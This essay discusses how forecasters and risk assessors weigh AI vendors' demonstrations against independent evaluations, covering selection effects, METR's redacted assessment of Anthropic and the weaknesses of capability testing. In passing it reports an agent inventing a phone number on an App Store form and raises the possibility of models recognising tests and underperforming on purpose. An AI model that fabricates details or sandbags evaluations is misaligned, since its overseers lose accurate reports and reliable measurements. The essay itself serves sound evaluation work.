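A demonstration deserves more weight if a weak agent would have been unlikely to produce it. The number of attempts is the most useful thing a vendor can disclose. In the running example, the likelihood ratio is 16 if the agent first succeeds on the first job, 3.4 if on the second, and 0.7 if on the third. A report that the first success came on the third job would therefore slightly lower the probability of A, which may be one reason vendors seldom publish such reports.

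If a vendor discloses *c* successes in *N* attempts at a task, readers can work out how easily it could have produced a video. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* gives the standard estimate of the chance that *k* attempts include at least one success:

1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With four successes in 20 attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts is 72%. The developer of an agent that fails four times out of five could therefore usually film a success within five attempts.

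A demonstration is also more informative if outsiders choose the task, but only if strong and weak agents would perform differently on it. Outsiders set the problems for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and several companies tested their models on them. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the results were still uninformative, partly because only one of the six problems was hard, instead of the usual two. If a strong agent passes a task 99% of the time and a weak one 90%, a success has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, whoever chose the task.

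Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* adds that models often generate several solutions and submit the one they grade highest. If the model itself chooses, that step is part of the system's ability, but producing and grading several solutions can take far more computing than a single attempt. The Olympiad's president said the organizers couldn't confirm how much computing the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

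The best of many attempts is more informative when the task has no ceiling. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) prove in *Strategic Sample Selection* that selected results can be more or less informative than the same number of random ones, depending on how the results vary. On a pass-or-fail job, even a weak agent will probably pass at least once in 50 attempts, and that pass looks the same as a strong agent's. On an open-ended scale, a strong agent's best score can still stand out. For two agents whose scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best of 50 attempts varies less than half as much as a single attempt, so the difference between the agents is easier to see. This works only if both agents had the same number of attempts. Forecasters therefore have a reason to give more weight to a vendor's largest finished program than to another small repair.

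Logs and records of human help show how much of the work an agent did itself and how much people did. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with five human interventions, four because of Apple's rules or a software crash and one because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form, which nobody would have learned from the finished app.

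The whole project cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had reached a decision. Anyone who saw only the total would have badly overestimated the cost of making an app. Costs also help readers judge whether a demonstration was picked from many attempts, because a vendor is much less likely to have made 50 secret attempts at $20,000 each than at $25 each.

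Kapoor and colleagues surveyed similar projects, including Cursor's browser and Anthropic's compiler. Almost every published account lacked a clear statement of the ability being tested, a record of human help, public logs, or a report of cost alongside results.

Public code is the best protection against a staged success because outsiders can run it, as they did with Cursor's browser within days. But even a complete record of one run can't establish that an agent is dependable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures how consistent an agent's results, steps, and use of time and money are over repeated runs.

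### A rule for combining the evidence

Forecasters could base their central estimate on independent measurements. They could then use demonstrations to adjust the probability of unusually high ability and to help decide what to measure next.

Forecasts should rely mainly on measurements because they include failures. If an outsider picks ten jobs and the agent completes eight, the result favors A (80% reliable) over B (5% reliable) by about 190 million to 1. The selected video favored A by only 1.08 to 1. Real uncertainty is never limited to two success rates, but the comparison shows that even a small test is much more informative than a selected video if it reports every result. Answer.AI's trial of 20 tasks was more informative about Devin's reliability than all of the launch videos.

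A demonstration should move a forecast most when nobody has measured the ability it shows. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that agents can sometimes finish month-long, well-specified software projects, and a company then announces that its agents have done so. The forecaster thinks such an announcement would have a 60% chance of appearing if agents had the ability, and a 10% chance if they didn't, because of exaggeration or hidden help. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the forecaster's probability rises from 10% to 40%. If the company also publishes working code, which reduces the chance of a false claim from 10% to 2%, the probability rises to 77% instead. The forecaster still has little reason to change the median estimate for ordinary, loosely specified work.

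Under this rule, the Devin videos would have moved a forecast only slightly in March 2024. Devin's 79 successes on SWE-bench had already shown that it could fix some bugs, so the video of the sympy repair added almost nothing. The videos of Devin deploying a website and running a stranger's code showed work that SWE-bench didn't cover. They were reason to think it somewhat more likely that agents would soon handle such jobs, and to ask for tests of that work. CORE-Bench tested agents on running unfamiliar code in September 2024, and SWE-Lancer tested them on Upwork jobs in February 2025.

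Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners agree in advance on events that would make them revisit their assumptions, such as an AI system completing a multiweek software project on its own. Under this rule, planners should promptly test a vendor's claim of such an event before accepting that it happened.

### Objections to the rule

Some of these conclusions hold even if the probabilities in the examples are only guesses. The agent's chance of producing a success under A can't exceed 100%, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed one divided by the chance under B. If the agent under B succeeds on 5% of tries and gets ten of them, its chance of at least one success is about 40%, which limits the ratio to about 2.5. A forecaster who thinks ten unreported tries are plausible doesn't need more precise estimates to conclude that the video can't justify much confidence in the agent's reliability.

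Companies also have reputations to protect, which is a good reason to think that outright fakes are uncommon and that demonstrations may be more honest than assumed in the examples. But showing only the best results is normal in advertising and does little harm to a company's reputation when people discover it. Grossman notes that a seller has the greatest incentive to mislead when buyers have never used the product and will never deal with the seller again. Almost no one had used Devin when it launched, so the first condition was met.

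Measurements can be as selective as demonstrations, since vendors often choose which scores to announce. Forecasters should ask how many other scores the vendor could have published. A vendor's score that counts every failure still deserves more weight than a video, and a score measured by an outsider deserves even more.

Most forecasters have underestimated progress, and some will worry that the rule would make them even slower to recognize it. They can correct for past underestimates directly by assuming faster growth in the central estimate. Demonstrations would be a poor guide to the size of that correction, because the largest misses in the AI Digest's survey were about hacking and revenue, and none of the disputed demonstrations from 2022 to 2024 was about either. But the rule would do harm if forecasters used it to justify ignoring every vendor. *Read the Sequences* warns against dismissing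 a fact merely because somebody selected it, and a selected success can still be strong evidence against C.

The strongest objection is that forecasters now lack measurements where they need them most. METR couldn't put an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's ability at software tasks, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Without a usable measurement, a forecaster has to rely more on demonstrations and should be much less certain of the central estimate. In such cases, Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing several imperfect signals instead of waiting for a definitive one.

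Repeating a demonstration can also turn it into a rough measurement, as Carlini did by giving his compiler task to successive Claude models. Outsiders could do the same with a vendor's showcase project by running it several times, changing the specification, and reporting every failure.

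## Should risk assessors weigh demonstrations differently from forecasters?

A demonstration that hardly changes a forecast can still be a good reason for a risk assessor to order a test. A forecaster only has to be accurate, but a risk assessor has to decide whether to test a model, restrict it or wait, and missing a danger may do far more harm than raising a false alarm. Both should arrive at the same probability after watching the same video, but the assessor may need to act even when that probability is very low.

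### When a 3% chance justifies a test

Suppose that missing a dangerous ability would cost $100 million, and a test that would catch it costs $2 million. The test is worth running if the assessor thinks the ability is more than 2% likely to exist. If a demonstration raises that estimate from 1% to 3%, the expected loss from not testing rises from $1 million to $3 million, and the assessor should test. About 97 of every 100 such tests will find nothing, but the 100 tests together cost $200 million and prevent about $300 million in losses.

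The same change barely affects a forecaster's record. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 3%, a forecaster who stays at 1% scores worse than one who moves to 3% by an average of 0.02², or 0.0004, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Raising a probability from 1% to 3% requires a likelihood ratio of only about three. A video chosen from many attempts can easily provide that much evidence that an agent sometimes succeeds, but not that it is reliable. For some dangers, occasional success is what matters. A hacker can run an agent 50 times and ignore 49 failures, as a vendor can when making a video, but a customer who needs ordinary work done has to deal with the failures.

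In the AI Digest's survey, taken around the start of 2025, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high that year. OpenAI did raise it, and Epoch AI counts the forecast as an underestimate. It thinks the main reason was that respondents didn't expect models to give non-experts much useful help. But a risk assessor with the costs in the example would have started testing at 2%, so a forecast of 30% would have been high enough to prompt testing.

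### What a failed test leaves open

The example assumes the test always detects the ability. If it does so only half the time, testing at a probability of 3% prevents an expected loss of 1.5, which is less than the test costs. The assessor then needs a probability above 4% to justify testing. A negative result is also much less reassuring, because it lowers the probability from 3% to only about 1.5%, compared with 0.15% for a test that detects 95% of cases.

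Tests of AI models often miss abilities because of poor elicitation, which means the testers didn't get the model to show all it can do. A model that fails with one set of tools may succeed with better ones, or with more attempts, so a low score is only a lower bound on its ability. A newer scaffold nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, and ten attempts instead of one added several points to an agent's score on OSWorld. But METR found no significant gain from commercial scaffolds, so assessors can't add a standard correction to every score.

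Safeguards can also hide ability. Anthropic sells its strongest models in two versions, Fable for the public and Mythos, which has looser safeguards, for approved customers. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model, yet Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Safeguards against hacking had interfered with tasks that involved no hacking. An outsider who could test only Fable would have measured the model and its restrictions together.

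Outsiders also have far less computing power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough figure that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as everyone else. Nobody can convert that into points on a benchmark, but it is a reason to doubt that a short outside test finds a model's limits.

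More effort may not help if the model knows it is being tested and fails on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists several limitations of its analysis of misaligned models: models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, their abilities might change suddenly with scale, and they might recognize tests more often than testers realize.

A model that has memorized the answers can also score too high. But for an assessor worried about a dangerous ability, a failed test is usually more misleading than an inflated score.

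### Anthropic's judgment on biological weapons

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that tie precautions to capability thresholds. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

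Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes much of the evidence. Teams used the model for 16 hours on a research scenario about either rare earths or bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports made with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they couldn't have finished in time without the model. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made "subtle yet pervasive" errors of judgment, such as treating minor variations on existing work as new.

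These elaborate tests had people do realistic work, but several of the results are estimates. Nobody timed a group working without the model, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged how much AI had helped them. The low feasibility scores are probably the best evidence that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but they also depend on how well the teams used it. Anthropic reported that the teams had significant operational problems that were not necessarily caused by the model, and better tools might have produced better reports.

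Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but objected that Anthropic hadn't made clear what result would have changed it. Each model scores somewhat higher than the last, and Anthropic then decides whether the increase is enough. Someday a model will overcome the weaknesses that now hold these reports back, and he was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

Anthropic released a set of demonstrations on the same day as the judgment. It reported in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in only 30 hours, settled two open questions about black holes, and designed three electronic devices that worked. None of this is biology, and solutions in physics and mathematics may be easier to check than a laboratory plan. Still, a model that solves open problems in physics can sometimes do original research, which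 bears directly on CB-2. These successes don't show that the model would pass a similar test in biology, but an assessor could reasonably use them to ask for one, with the physicists' methods and tools adapted to a harmless problem.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much better access than an ordinary outside tester when it assessed how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

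METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and an index that included every developer's models gave 1.4.

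METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), the Associated Press reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR also understood that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

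Doubling the pace of AI progress would require a far greater speed-up in researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes from both computing power and better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing for experiments. If these matter equally and computing stays fixed, labor has to increase by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she suggests roughly ten times, with great uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times, but such reports are weak support. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

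Readers of METR's assessment can't check most of the evidence for it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. By contrast, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions except what METR noted in the text.

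The redactions soon became a political dispute. In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to provide it in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), but broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

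### Between a vendor's claim and an independent measurement

METR's assessment falls between a vendor's claim and an independent measurement. Anthropic produced the data and decided which evidence the public could read, but METR chose how to analyse the data, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR had sole control of its conclusions. The assessment is most like an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts, but without a second auditor.

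An opinion like METR's deserves much more weight than the testimonials that accompanied Devin, one of which came from an investor. METR had time and data, was not paid, and has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. But its opinion deserves less weight than its public time horizons, because statisticians could redo those calculations and check which conclusions held up. Other readers might have found the case stronger or weaker if they had seen the redacted evidence. METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

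The assessment did correct a public claim, unexpectedly by suggesting that AI's effect might be larger than stated. Anthropic had reported publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

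Critics of Devin accused Cognition of claiming too much, whereas METR found that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration. A company may benefit from appearing to progress quickly when it is preparing to sell shares, but from staying below a threshold when it is reporting on its own risks. So an assessor can't discount everything a vendor publishes by the same amount.

Anthropic set its threshold at a doubling of progress that AI plausibly helped to cause, and its policy applies whether the company observes such a doubling or only expects one. On 9 November it judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a day later Anthropic declared in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, citing "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

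It makes sense to let an expectation trigger precautions, since benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had once noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But Anthropic redacted its forecasts of future models, among other evidence, from METR's report, so outsiders can't judge this decision either. The company's best evidence may often be what it least wants to share. When it attributed a jump in the earlier Mythos Preview's ability to human researchers, it described its most direct evidence for that as "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

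### The cost of false alarms

If assessors react to every impressive video, they will waste a lot of work. The METR assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's time, and few organizations could do it. With the costs in the earlier example, testing after each of a hundred demonstrations that leave the probability at 1% costs 200 in total and prevents losses of only 100.

Unnecessary restrictions hurt users too. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its conservative safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but biologists could expect to meet them more often than most people. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that by August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms,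 while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Many of the original blocks had probably prevented nothing dangerous.

Warnings based on overstated claims can also make later warnings less credible. If the forum reader who misunderstood Devin's benchmark score had emailed members of the European Parliament about it, members who later read about Answer.AI's trial would have had good reason to ignore the next warning.

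Vendors can profit from alarm about their products. In the Fable 5 launch post, Anthropic told customers that the model surpassed any it had made generally available, and that without safeguards people could use it to cause serious damage. Both claims may well be true, but the warning also promotes the product by implying that it is powerful. Assessors who repeat a vendor's alarming claim without testing it help the vendor market its product.

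### Let a demonstration trigger a test

These objections mostly count against restricting a model or issuing a public warning because of a demonstration, and much less against testing the model. Suppose that restricting a model causes a loss of 30, because many people lose a useful tool, but prevents a loss of 100 if the danger is real. Restriction then makes sense only if the probability of danger is above 30%. A demonstration that raises the probability to 3% justifies a test that causes a loss of 2, but 3% is far too low to justify restriction. If the test catches 90% of real cases and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others, a positive result raises the probability from 3% to 36%, and the assessor can restrict the model.

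Assessors can lower the average cost by running a quick check first and the full test only on flagged cases. At a 3% probability, a check that costs 0.2, flags 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would reduce the average cost from 2 to about 0.45. If the full test never misses, the expected loss prevented would fall only from 3 to 2.7, and checking would be worthwhile at any probability above about half a percent. For a coding agent, the quick check could be a few attempts at a task like the one in the video, with an outsider choosing the details.

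Sometimes a vendor's demonstration shows a model doing something that testers couldn't get it to do. The testers should then ask for the vendor's tools, prompts and computing budget, and try again. If they reproduce the success, they no longer need to trust the video. If they can't, the question stays open, because they may still be eliciting the ability badly. Before they start, they should write down which result would lead them to recommend restrictions. That would answer Mowshowitz's complaint about the biology threshold and make it harder for an exciting video or a commercial deadline to influence the verdict.

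All of this requires access that a developer can refuse. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. The institute's tests appear again in the system card for Mythos 5.2 two months later, so the refusal didn't last, but the company made the decision both times. If a vendor publishes an impressive demonstration and then refuses a test, an assessor has no negative result to justify lowering the probability that the ability is real, and should prepare for it in ways that don't need the vendor's consent.
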